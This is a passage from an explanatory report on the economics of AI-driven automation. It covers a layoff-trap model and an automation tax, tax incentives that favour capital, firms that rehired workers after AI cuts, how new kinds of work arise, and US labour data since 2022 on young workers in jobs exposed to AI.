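| Firms in the market | Sales the firm itself loses per automated task | Share of tasks each firm automates | Gain in profit, averaged over all the firm's tasks | Fall in workers' income |
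|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14.00 | 35.0% | $2.45 | 24.5% |
| 2 | $7.00 | 52.5% | $1.84 | 36.8% |
| 10 | $1.40 | 66.5% | $0.47 | 46.6% |
| Very many | almost nothing | 70.0% | $0.00 | 49.0% |

The firms' joint profit is highest at 35% automation, regardless of how many firms there are. With very many firms, each automates twice that much, and the entire profit gain from automation disappears.

An agreement among firms to stop automating would not work, because each firm would gain by breaking it and its rivals couldn't easily see how it divides its work between people and machines. Suppose AI costs $30 a task, so it saves only $10, and integration is free. One firm among ten gains $8.60 per task by automating, whatever the others do. But if all ten automate, each saves $10 and loses $14 in sales, so each ends up $4 a task worse off than if none had. A universal basic income, a regular payment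 to everyone, wouldn't change a firm's decision either, because it adds the same amount to the firm's sales whether or not it automates.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that other firms lose because of it. In the table's ten-firm market, the tax would be $12.60 per task and would bring automation back to 35%. A government would have to find out how much each firm had automated, and firms might move the work abroad.

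The case for such a tax depends on what happens to the money that firms save. When AI cuts the cost of a task from $40 to $14, the worker loses $40 of pay. Of that, $12 goes to the reviewer, $2 goes to the compute supplier, and $26 goes to customers if competition lowers the price, or to the owners if it doesn't. Total spending falls only if these people spend less of the $40 than the worker would have.

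In the basic version of the model, owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. The firms make and sell the same quantity as before, but at a lower price because customers have less money. The model counts the lower price as a loss to firms but not as a gain to buyers, who as a group still get as many goods as before. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that their money-based measure understates what consumers gain when AI also raises output. They also calculate that, in their example, owners would have to spend half of their profits on the firms' products to remove the problem.

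The result also depends heavily on the assumption that workers spend half of their income in the market. No single industry sells that much to its own staff. If accountants spend 1% of their income on accounting, each automated task costs accounting firms 28 cents in sales. Those firms would then automate 70% of their tasks instead of the ideal 69.3%, a difference that hardly matters. The trap is serious only if a large part of the economy automates at once. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that layoffs in one industry also cut sales in others. That is true, but the money customers save in one industry also adds to sales in others.

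Esposito and Zhang make nearly the opposite assumption. In their model a single household, representing everyone, owns the firms and the compute suppliers, so the people who lose wages also receive the profits. This assumption rules out the trap. They simulate a 50% rise in the efficiency of compute together with a fall in the effort needed to start new products. After 15 years real wages are 4.4% higher and consumption is 6.5% higher, partly because new products come to market. In practice most people own few shares, so the truth probably lies between the two models. Where it lies depends on how much of the saving reaches customers.

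In the layoff-trap model, new firms don't solve the problem of excess automation, because with more competitors each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales and has less reason to hold back. The excess would vanish if laid-off workers found new jobs at the same pay, and firms would automate too little if the new jobs paid more. The model leaves out central banks, which could cut interest rates to make up for a general fall in spending.

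Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the evidence for their argument would be profits that fall during mass layoffs. They add that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough for this to show, and they describe the trap as a weakness in the economy, not a crisis under way.

### So-so automation and the tax system

Under the adoption rule, a firm will automate even for a very small saving. If compute in the first example cost $27 instead of $2, the total with AI would be $39, and the firm would still adopt it. In this case of so-so automation, people would lose the same $28 of paid work on each task, but the firm would save $1 instead of $26.

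Supermarket self-checkout is the usual example of so-so automation, because it removes the cashier but leaves the scanning to the customer. The Tax Foundation, a US research group, objects that this ignores the other useful work cashiers can do once they leave the till. Cashiers at the Singapore supermarkets did go on to pack shopping and fill shelves, but those stores were short of staff. For AI, the so-so stage may be temporary, because the same layoffs bring a much larger gain as the cost of compute falls from $27 to $2.

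US taxes encourage marginal automation because they are higher on labour than on the technology that replaces it. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that the United States taxed labour at between 25.5% and 33.5%, but software and equipment at about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after a 2017 tax reform. At a labour tax of 25%, a worker who costs the firm $40 an hour takes home $30. If a machine can do the work for $35, the firm saves $5 an hour by automating. Without the tax, the firm could pay the worker the same $30 and would have kept them.

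Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Moving to these rates would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1% and raise employment by 4.0%. Welfare would rise by much less, equivalent to a 0.38% increase in consumption. These results come from a model and depend on how strongly work and saving respond to taxes, which economists dispute.

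The gap has widened since. A 2025 law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, permanently lets firms deduct the full cost of equipment and software in the year they buy it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), the law cut the effective tax rate on new corporate equipment from 10.8% to 3.3% and the rate on packaged software from 20.2% to 1.8%. The Service's method differs from that of Acemoglu and colleagues, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable, but the direction of change is clear.

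The effect on automation is probably modest. The Service estimates that the write-offs made business capital 2.3% cheaper to use, enough to raise investment by about 1.4%. They directly benefit companies that buy servers or software, but help firms that rent their AI only indirectly, since those firms could already deduct the rental fee at once, as they do wages. Erica York of the Tax Foundation sees the change as removing a tax penalty on investment. Someone could agree and still think the system is tilted against workers, because a lower tax on labour would also narrow the gap between labour and capital taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues find that cutting labour taxes would have raised employment much more than the capital tax cuts of 2000 to 2018 did.

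### Firms that hired people back

The adoption rule works only if the firm estimates review time correctly, and some firms have misjudged it. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna estimated that this was the work of 700 full-time agents.

Little more than a year later, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far, according to 虎嗅网's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), a Chinese article on employers who regretted AI layoffs. Klarna began trying out remote human agents so that customers could always reach a person.

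Klarna reversed only part of the cut. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said the workforce had shrunk by about 40%, partly because of AI and partly because people left during a hiring freeze (新浪网, *瑞典金融科技公司Klarna：AI帮助公司员工人数缩减40%*, 2026). Klarna also offered the new customer-service work on terms closer to those of ride-hailing drivers.

Other firms have reversed or cancelled job cuts for similar reasons. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew 45 job cuts after it launched an AI phone service and calls to human staff rose. *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that Ford is also rehiring. Meta planned to cut some teams by as much as 60%, carried out a first round in May 2026, and cancelled a second set for November. *Şirketlerin "insansız çalışma" hayali duvara çarptı* (Karaca, 2026) attributes the cancellation to smaller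 gains than the company expected.

Surveys suggest these are more than isolated cases. Careerminds, which helps people who have lost their jobs, surveyed 600 human-resources staff who had taken part in layoffs over the previous year. More than three quarters said their company had cut staff because of AI or similar technology. About 55% of the companies concluded that the cuts had not been worth it because AI needed more human oversight than they had planned for. More than half began rehiring within six months. The recruitment agency Robert Half found that 32% of firms that had removed posts because of AI later restored the same or similar ones. Both companies earn money from people changing jobs, so they have some stake in the results, and their respondents may not be typical.

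Even on these figures, most of the cuts lasted. Only 36% of companies in the Careerminds survey had refilled more than half of the posts they removed, and about two thirds of those in the Robert Half survey had restored none. Some rehired workers returned for less money, including one who came back after six weeks at 40% lower pay.

The reversals show that firms underestimated the review time, v, and sometimes the cost of annoying customers. They don't show that v will stay high, since Klarna made its cuts with the AI of 2024 and better systems need less checking. A firm that rehired people because review used up 97% of the time AI was meant to save will face the same decision again if that share falls to 60%. Each task would then cost $26 with AI instead of $40, and the firm's competitors will make the same comparison.

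## Where new jobs come from and why they arrive late

The adoption rule explains why firms hand existing tasks to machines, but not why they would create new tasks for people. Economists have long answered the worry that work will run out by arguing that machines make people richer, and that richer people always want more things that somebody has to produce. In 1891 the British economist David Schloss attacked the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to go round, which he called the theory of the lump of labour.

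Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that the reply is incomplete because it holds only if workers keep their share of national income. In the United States, that share has fallen by about 6 percentage points since the early 2000s. New kinds of work have appeared, so the variety of jobs has grown. Without this new work, automation would keep shrinking workers' share and crowd people into fewer and fewer kinds of job. But new work can come years after job losses, and it often goes to people other than those who lost their jobs.

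### Counting new kinds of work

People describe their jobs in their own words on US census forms, and clerks sort the answers using an index of roughly 30,000 job titles. When clerks repeatedly find a title that is not in the index, they tell their managers, who decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018 and discarded additions that only reworded an old title. The remaining additions include aeroplane designer (1950), mental-health counsellor (1970), artificial intelligence specialist (2000) and sommelier (2010).

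"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers. A new title often marks a speciality that has grown large enough to list, not work that nobody did before. The Census Bureau added "sommelier" in 2010, for example, but people poured wine for a living long before that.

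The 60% is also an estimate, since the census doesn't publish the number of people in each detailed title. It relies on a method the economist Jeffrey Lin devised in 2011. If an occupation has 200 titles and 10 of them are new, the method assumes that 5% of its workers do new work. But a new title usually starts with few workers. For 1940, researchers can read what every person wrote on the census form, and Autor and colleagues found only 2.6% of workers in titles that the index had added over the previous decade. Lin's method gives 9.7%, according to Esposito and Zhang.

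The 60% figure is probably less inflated than that, because many of the titles behind it have had decades to attract workers. The Census Bureau also seldom deletes old titles that nobody uses any more, which makes the new ones look like a smaller part of the total. The evidence is stronger for the loose claim that new titles account for a large part of today's work than for any exact percentage.

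Figures for single decades are even less reliable. By Lin's count, new work made up 8.2% of employment in 1990 and 4.4% in 2000. Esposito and Zhang used the title lists from *New Frontiers* and got 3.8% and 11.4% for the same years. The share roughly halved in the first series and tripled in the second, apparently because the two start from different lists of existing titles. Neither series is a sound basis for saying that new work now arrives faster or slower than it used to.

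### What brings new work about

The 60% does not mean that automation created the new titles, or that they made up for the work machines took over. Autor and colleagues tested the first idea by comparing the wording of US patents from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They treated a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers do, as a 1976 machine for processing mail did. Patents that resembled what an occupation produces were treated as augmentation, meaning technology that makes workers' output better or more varied. For example, a 1999 method of strengthening fingernails gave nail technicians a new service to sell.

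New job titles appeared in occupations with many augmentation patents. Automation patents made no difference to where they appeared, although the same occupations often had many of both. Demand also mattered. Occupations that faced a surge of Chinese imports after 1990 lost jobs and gained fewer new titles than others. Changes in the age of the population raised demand for other occupations, such as practical nursing, and those gained more new titles.

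This counts against the idea that each wave of automation brings its own replacement jobs. Automation may still help indirectly through the productivity effect, but a comparison between occupations can't detect this because the benefit appears in occupations that weren't automated.

### The balance since 1980

Autor and colleagues also estimated how the two kinds of patent affected the number of jobs. To separate cause from coincidence, they used patents that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier. The table shows the effect on an occupation's employment growth over ten years, compared with other occupations in the same industry.

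| Period | 10% more augmentation patents | 10% more automation patents | 10% more of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | +0.52% | −0.28% | +0.24% |
| 1980–2018 | +0.28% | −0.51% | −0.23% |

In the later period, augmentation added about half as much employment as before, and automation removed nearly twice as much. The margins of error are wide enough that the true effect of automation before 1980 could be zero. A simpler calculation with narrower margins shows the same shift, but Autor and colleagues warn that their measure of patents is too crude for definitive conclusions. The table only compares occupations with one another, so it doesn't show whether total employment suffered. Total employment grew a great deal between 1980 and 2018.

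Acemoglu and Restrepo reached a similar conclusion in a 2019 paper using industry-level data. Gunn summarises their results in *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*. Between 1947 and 1987, the displacement and reinstatement effects cancelled out, and the wage bill per head of population grew by 2.5% a year. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement was much larger and reinstatement much smaller, and the wage bill per head grew by only 1.33% a year and hardly at all after 2000. In manufacturing, displacement alone cut the demand for labour by about 30%.

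If growth had continued at 2.5% a year, the wage bill per head would have been about 41% higher in 2017 than it was. Most of that shortfall seems to come from slow productivity growth and not directly from a lack of new tasks. Displacement and reinstatement cancelled out before 1987, so productivity must have supplied nearly all of the 2.5%. After 1987 productivity grew by about 1.54% a year, and this drop accounts for roughly one percentage point of the 1.17-point slowdown. This rough estimate, which leaves out shifts of work between industries, fits a period of so-so automation.

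A cruder check by Esposito and Zhang gives a less pessimistic result. By Lin's method, job titles added to the index between 1990 and 2018 accounted for the equivalent of 32.4 million full-time workers in 2018. Occupations that grew more slowly than total employment over the same years ended up with 29.6 million fewer workers than if they had kept pace. New work was 1.09 times as large as these relative losses. But the ratio would be below one if the method overstated new work by a tenth, and its overstatement for 1940 was far larger. Automation also did not cause all of the losses.

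Industrial robots are a narrower case. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared American local labour markets that adopted many robots with those that adopted few. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, according to *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026). In a region where 600,000 of a million adults work, 600 more robots would mean 2,000 fewer people in work, or slightly more than three for each robot. Manual factory workers lost the most. Robots that weld and paint are a poor guide to AI in offices, but the study is good evidence that displacement can outweigh the other two effects when a technology mainly replaces people.

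### New firms in the computer age

New employers are another sign of new work, and Esposito and Zhang's November 2026 paper is mainly about them. Both authors work at micro1, an AI company, so they have a stake in the view that AI creates jobs as well as destroying them. But they use public data and report results that give that view little support.

Between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread through American offices, firms in their first year added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while all older firms together lost almost a million. By 1998, firms that first hired someone in 1978 or later held 42% of payroll jobs. They had added 43.1 million jobs since 1978, and firms that already existed then had lost 5.7 million. Five years after starting, the firms founded in a given year together still had about 80% of their original number of jobs.

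This is partly arithmetic, because a firm in its first year can only add jobs, and two decades of new firms will hold a large share of employment with or without a new technology. New firms also don't necessarily do new work. A restaurant that opened in 1990, for example, hired cooks and waiters.

A better test is whether the pattern was stronger where there was more automation, so Esposito and Zhang compared 84 industries. When two industries differed by one standard deviation in their exposure to automation patents, a typical gap, firms founded before 1977 had lost more jobs by 1982 in the more exposed industry. The extra loss was about 5% of the industry's 1978 employment. By 1998 it had grown to 9.4%, but newer firms in the more exposed industry had offset 5.9 percentage points of it.

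Esposito and Zhang expected job losses first and gains later, but only the early loss is well established. The 1998 gain is smaller than its standard error, and it appears only when they compare industries within the same broad sector. Without that restriction, newer firms added considerably fewer jobs in the more exposed industries than elsewhere, so new jobs may well have come in parts of the economy quite different from those that automated.

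### Why the speed of arrival matters

One reason for the delay, in Esposito and Zhang's model, is that a firm with an established product can use AI immediately to serve its customers with fewer paid hours, but needs time to find more customers. New products take longer because someone has to think of them, build them and find buyers, often in the founder's own unpaid time, before there is a reason to hire anyone. So paid hours fall first and recover afterwards.

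In the main simulation, compute becomes 50% more efficient. If this happens all at once, paid hours fall by 4.6% immediately and take about three years to recover. If it happens over seven years, about as fast as people have taken up AI at work, hours never fall by more than 0.23% and recover after about seven years. In an economy with 160 million full-time workers, the largest fall is equivalent to losing 7.4 million jobs in the first case and about 370,000 in the second.

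| Time the gain takes to arrive | Deepest fall in paid hours | Deepest fall if existing products never find more customers |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| 2 years | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| 5 years | 0.40% | 0.91% |
| 7 years | 0.23% | 0.59% |
| 10 years | 0.07% | 0.26% |

The same technology can cause a deep slump or one too small to notice, depending on how quickly firms adopt it. If they adopt it slowly, sales and new products have time to grow while AI is still taking over tasks.

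These figures probably understate the danger. The gain in AI's efficiency is modest, and even the largest one Esposito and Zhang try only doubles it. They also assume that, however good AI becomes, a person spends 20% of the original time reviewing each task it does, and every product needs some human upkeep. New products therefore always create paid work, so the recovery partly follows from these assumptions.

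The model has no unemployment either. In the sudden case, real wages drop by 9.2%, and paid hours fall because people choose to work less at the lower wage. Real employers rarely cut everyone's pay by that much and are more likely to lay people off, so a sudden shock would probably eliminate more jobs than the model predicts.

Fewer paid hours are not always bad, however. Esposito and Zhang also simulate people who prefer to take more of their extra income as free time. After 15 years, these people work about 0.5% fewer hours and consume over 5% more than they would have without AI.

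### No link so far between exposure and jobs

To see whether AI has started this sequence, Esposito and Zhang sorted 72 American industries by their exposure to language models, using scores from Eloundou and colleagues. They followed job flows from the end of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to the first quarter of 2026. In the average industry, new workplaces added jobs equal to 16.2% of 2019 employment, and existing workplaces lost jobs equal to 13.6%.

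Exposure made almost no difference to either number. An industry one standard deviation more exposed than another ended up with 0.85% less employment, but given the margin of error, the true difference could be anywhere from a 2.8% loss to a 1.1% gain.

Esposito and Zhang note that their model predicts this result if AI's gains arrive over seven years, and that the result also fits AI having no effect on payrolls. The slow version of their model predicts a fall of a quarter of one per cent, which is far too small for such an imprecise test to detect, so the test could not have produced evidence against it. The result fits a moderate loss nearly as well, and makes only a sudden shock of about 4.6% unlikely. An industry average can also hide losses in particular occupations or age groups, where researchers who report jobs lost to AI have mostly looked.

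The evidence that people are starting more firms is clearer. Esposito and Zhang cite two 2026 studies of industries in which AI can do much of the work of setting up a business. One finds that the number of new firms rose by more than 10% after ChatGPT's release, and the other puts the increase at about 20%. The second also finds that these firms start smaller. A founder who uses AI instead of hiring a first employee adds a firm without adding a job, so counts of new firms may exaggerate how many jobs will follow.

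### Why the records count losses first

When a firm cuts a job, the loss appears in payroll figures within months. New work often begins with people those figures don't count, such as a founder who draws no salary or a freelancer with a few clients. It may also begin inside an existing job. A lawyer who now checks AI drafts instead of writing them is still counted as a lawyer.

Job classifications lag even further. Orville and Wilbur Wright gave their occupation in the 1900 census as bicycle merchant. In 1910 they were listed as inventors of aeroplanes, but the census's index of occupations had no entry for aeroplane designers until 1950.

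Esposito and Zhang calculate how much such delays distort payroll figures. If the figures record lost hours immediately but hours worked on new products one to three years late on average, a true fall of 0.23% looks like a fall of between 0.6% and 1.0%. The recovery, which takes about seven years, seems to take between 8 and 12.

Some recent growth in work has happened outside payroll jobs. In 2024 the number of US businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs. Esposito and Zhang convert the new businesses into about 1.3 million payroll jobs by comparing their average sales with average pay. That estimate is too high, because owners pay expenses out of sales and most of these businesses are part-time. Nobody knows how many of them AI helped create.

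The records also miss losses. For example, a freelancer whose clients switch to AI was never on a payroll, so the lost work doesn't appear. Esposito and Zhang assume that the figures include every lost hour immediately, which makes the statistics look more biased towards bad news than they probably are.

Without a time limit, the argument that new work is recorded late could be used to explain away any fall in employment. In the simulations, if AI's gains arrive over about seven years, measured hours fall by no more than about 1% and recover within about 12 years. A deeper or longer fall would be strong evidence against this version of the model.

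### Who bears the gap

Esposito and Zhang's model has only one household, so it can't show who loses and who gains. In practice, people who lose their work to a machine often have little chance of getting the new work. In a 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues used the job descriptions that people wrote on census forms in 1940 and 1950 and in a large government survey between 2011 and 2023. They found that new work went disproportionately to younger and better-educated people, even among workers in the same occupation and industry.

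In 1940, workers in new job titles also earned about 6% more than similar workers in old ones, although some of that gap may reflect ability that the census didn't record. The premium shrinks as more people learn the skills, so someone who retrains late gets less of it. Lin found that new work concentrates in densely populated areas with many skilled workers, so a person who loses a factory job in a small town might have to move to get it.

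The new work open to people without a degree has also become worse. Until 1980, much new work was in offices and factories and paid mid-level wages. Since then, Autor and colleagues find, new work for people without a degree has shifted sharply towards low-paid personal and health services. When a machinist loses a job and becomes a care assistant, the number of jobs stays the same but the worker earns less.

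In their survey of the task approach, Acemoglu and colleagues estimate how much this uneven exchange has mattered. They followed 500 groups of American workers, defined by characteristics such as age, sex and race, from 1980 to 2016.

| Change in a group's tasks | Relative hourly pay | Hours worked per adult |
|---|---|---|
| Loses 10% to automation | −12% | −8.2% |
| Gains 10% in new tasks | +8.5% | +26% |

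A group that both lost and gained 10% would have ended up with more work at slightly lower relative pay. But the losses and gains fell unevenly, and together they account for 67% to 84% of the change in pay differences between groups. All these figures compare groups with one another, so they don't show how many people became worse off in absolute terms.

A delay in the arrival of new work hurts older workers more. If new work takes seven years to arrive, a 25-year-old can train for it in the meantime, but a 58-year-old will be close to retirement. The older telephone operators were in much the same position as the 58-year-old, and they were the most likely to stop working altogether.

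In poorer countries the gap may not appear as unemployment. In much of Latin America around half of workers have informal jobs, with no legal protection or social insurance. Montes-Rojas and colleagues model what happens there when imported AI becomes cheaper. In their model, formal employment grows if AI mainly helps formal workers. If AI mainly replaces them, some move into informal work, so the number of people in work could stay much the same while many workers lost their pensions and job security.

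## What the labour data show since 2022

If AI removes work before new work appears, employment figures should show losses before gains. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so economists now have four years of data. They have looked at total employment, compared occupations where AI can do much of the work with those where it can't, and tried to count the jobs AI has created and destroyed.

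### Total employment

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The Labor Department also lowered its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs. The unemployment rate still fell from 4.1% to 4.0%.

November's fall of 6,000 jobs is too small to mean much, and officials described payrolls as "essentially unchanged", according to Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026). Monthly figures are also provisional. In early November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put October's gain at 165,000. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) gives an average gain of 47,000 a month from September to November, which implies a gain of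 about 147,000 in September and October together. The first estimates for those two months totalled about 225,000, so revisions removed roughly a third of the gain.

The changes by industry don't suggest that AI caused the losses. The largest loss, 31,000 jobs, was in leisure and hospitality, where AI does little of the work. Financial firms, which are much more exposed to AI, lost 5,000. Manufacturing gained 13,000, which Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) attributes partly to AI investment. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slower hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

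The fall in unemployment is less reassuring than it looks, since the rate probably fell because people stopped looking for work. In November, 178,000 people left the American labour force, about 0.1% of the total. The labour force shrank by a million over the year. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with net immigration close to zero, 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. Some of those who left may have given up after failing to find work, and the unemployment rate doesn't count them.

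Even so, the totals rule out a very large loss. If AI had removed 2% of American jobs, about 3.2 million, with nothing to replace them, and half of those workers had stopped looking for work, the other half would have added nearly a percentage point to the unemployment rate. Without AI, the rate would then have been about 3%, lower than at any time since the 1950s. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The first year has passed without any sign of this, but the five-year period runs until 2030.

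A mid-2026 overview by The Insider found no meaningful increase in unemployment in Europe or the United States, despite mass layoffs at technology companies.

### Whether exposed occupations shrank

Total employment can hold steady while the number of workers in individual occupations changes a lot. The Budget Lab at Yale University therefore tracks the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs at scale, that share should be shrinking in the most exposed occupations. Brookings, whose researchers worked on the project, reported that the mix of occupations was broadly stable over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

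The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in earlier periods, but the faster change had begun before AI spread at work. Exposure to AI had no visible relation to changes in employment or unemployment. According to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, the Lab reached the same conclusion in its 2026 update and compared the pattern with the spread of computers in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s.

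That comparison is only partly comforting, because computers took decades to reduce the number of accounting clerks. The occupational mix also doesn't show who does the work within an occupation. If a software firm stops hiring graduates but keeps its experienced engineers, the share of workers who are engineers may hardly change for years.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns this age difference. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They followed a fixed set of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, using the ratings from Eloundou and colleagues.

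Across all ages, employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had grown at the same rate as the others, every 100 would have become 110 instead of 89, a shortfall of 19%. The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

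The loss is too small to change total employment much. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups at the start. An 11% fall in employment among that 57% lowers total employment by at most 0.6%.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers, while few of those already employed lost a job. Young people also left highly exposed jobs less often, and the drop was at least as large as in the least exposed jobs. A hiring cut can shrink an age group quickly. Suppose an employer has 100 workers aged 22 to 25, hires 25 people aged 22 each year, and loses nobody except those who turn 26. If it starts hiring 22 a year instead, after four years it has 88 workers in that age group without dismissing anyone.

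Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at whether people in each occupation hand whole tasks to Claude or ask for help with them. Where handing over whole tasks was more common by one standard deviation, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew by about 10 percentage points less. The effect shrinks steadily with age and is less than one point for people over 50. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly used Claude for help.

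Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, finds the age pattern hard to believe. In *AI and jobs, again* he asks why a manager who needs fewer engineers because of AI would hire more 40-year-old ones. But the payroll data don't show firms favouring older workers in exposed jobs. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups, much as it did in other occupations. If AI takes over a beginner's main task, a firm can keep its experienced staff and stop hiring beginners. This explanation came after the finding, though, so the age pattern is weaker evidence for it than it would be if the explanation had predicted it.

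### Other explanations for weak entry-level hiring

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and firms usually hire less when borrowing costs more. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, replied to an earlier version of the payroll study and doubted that AI caused the weak hiring of young people. They warned that blaming AI alone could lead governments to choose the wrong remedies.

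Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several alternatives by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, allowing for one other difference at a time:

| Difference between occupations allowed for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | ±8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | ±9 |
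| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | ±10 |
| All three | −8.0 | ±11 |

Interest rates barely matter in this test because the jobs most sensitive to them, such as construction, are among the least exposed to AI. But the measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher borrowing costs affected software firms and other office employers. A better argument against interest rates as the cause is that the gap kept widening for years after they peaked.

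Technology companies also hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back, but that can't account for most of the gap. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms, the gap is only slightly smaller, and leaving out computer occupations makes almost no difference.

Controlling for education halves the gap, a bigger change than any other control produced, and the margin of error then includes zero. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Alternatively, AI may be best at what universities teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. The data aren't enough to show which explanation is right, because there are no low-exposure graduate jobs to compare with. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

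The timing is also ambiguous. Among young workers, the relative position of exposed occupations rose by about 13 points early in the pandemic, then began to fall well before ChatGPT was released. By November 2022 it was roughly back to its 2018 and 2019 level. It has since fallen about 17 points further, for a total drop of about 30 points from the peak. AI tools can't have started a decline that began before they spread, but a simple return to normal would have stopped in late 2022.

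Hiring has also been slow overall, which hurts people entering the labour market most because they don't already have jobs. This could hurt exposed occupations more, since many of them recruit graduates at 22. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears in jobs that don't need a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

Remote work could still explain the link between AI exposure and hiring. Managers may be less willing to train a beginner they seldom see, and the jobs people can do from home are often the ones AI can help with. In a 2026 study of online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that allowing for remote work greatly weakened the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to ADP payroll data and the link remained, so the disagreement probably comes from the data.

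### How far the payroll finding extends

The sample of ADP's clients overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and it includes only firms that survived the whole period. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, young workers' employment grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 points less at ADP's clients. The margin of error on the survey's figure includes zero.

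The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payrolls. They differ mainly on education, health and public administration. In the survey, exposed jobs in those sectors grew 25 points faster than the least exposed ones, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the answers. The evidence is therefore stronger for a loss of entry-level jobs in commercial offices than for a general loss of entry-level work, and some young people may have found similar jobs with public employers.

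Evidence on new graduates is mixed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first and earned 13% less, partly because they moved to lower-paying industries. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey for June to August 2026 and found no jump in graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they also counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

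Both findings can be true. A marketing graduate who works in a café counts as employed, and a problem limited to a few subjects has little effect on the average for all graduates. If the most exposed subjects produce a fifth of graduates, a 5-point fall in those graduates' employment rate lowers the overall rate by only one point, which could easily go undetected in a household survey. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher where people could work remotely.

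*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026), by the same team as the payroll study, finds no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI. It argues that no one can yet say how much of the gap among young workers AI has caused. A Brookings review goes further and calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. That seems too dismissive of a gap that has widened for more than three years, although the gap alone doesn't establish that AI is responsible.

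### Firms that adopted AI

Exposure scores don't show which employers use AI. Danish researchers can compare employers that use it with those that don't, because the government links surveys of firms and workers to wage records.

In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and office clerks. They compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024, chatbots had not changed average earnings or recorded hours by more than 2%.

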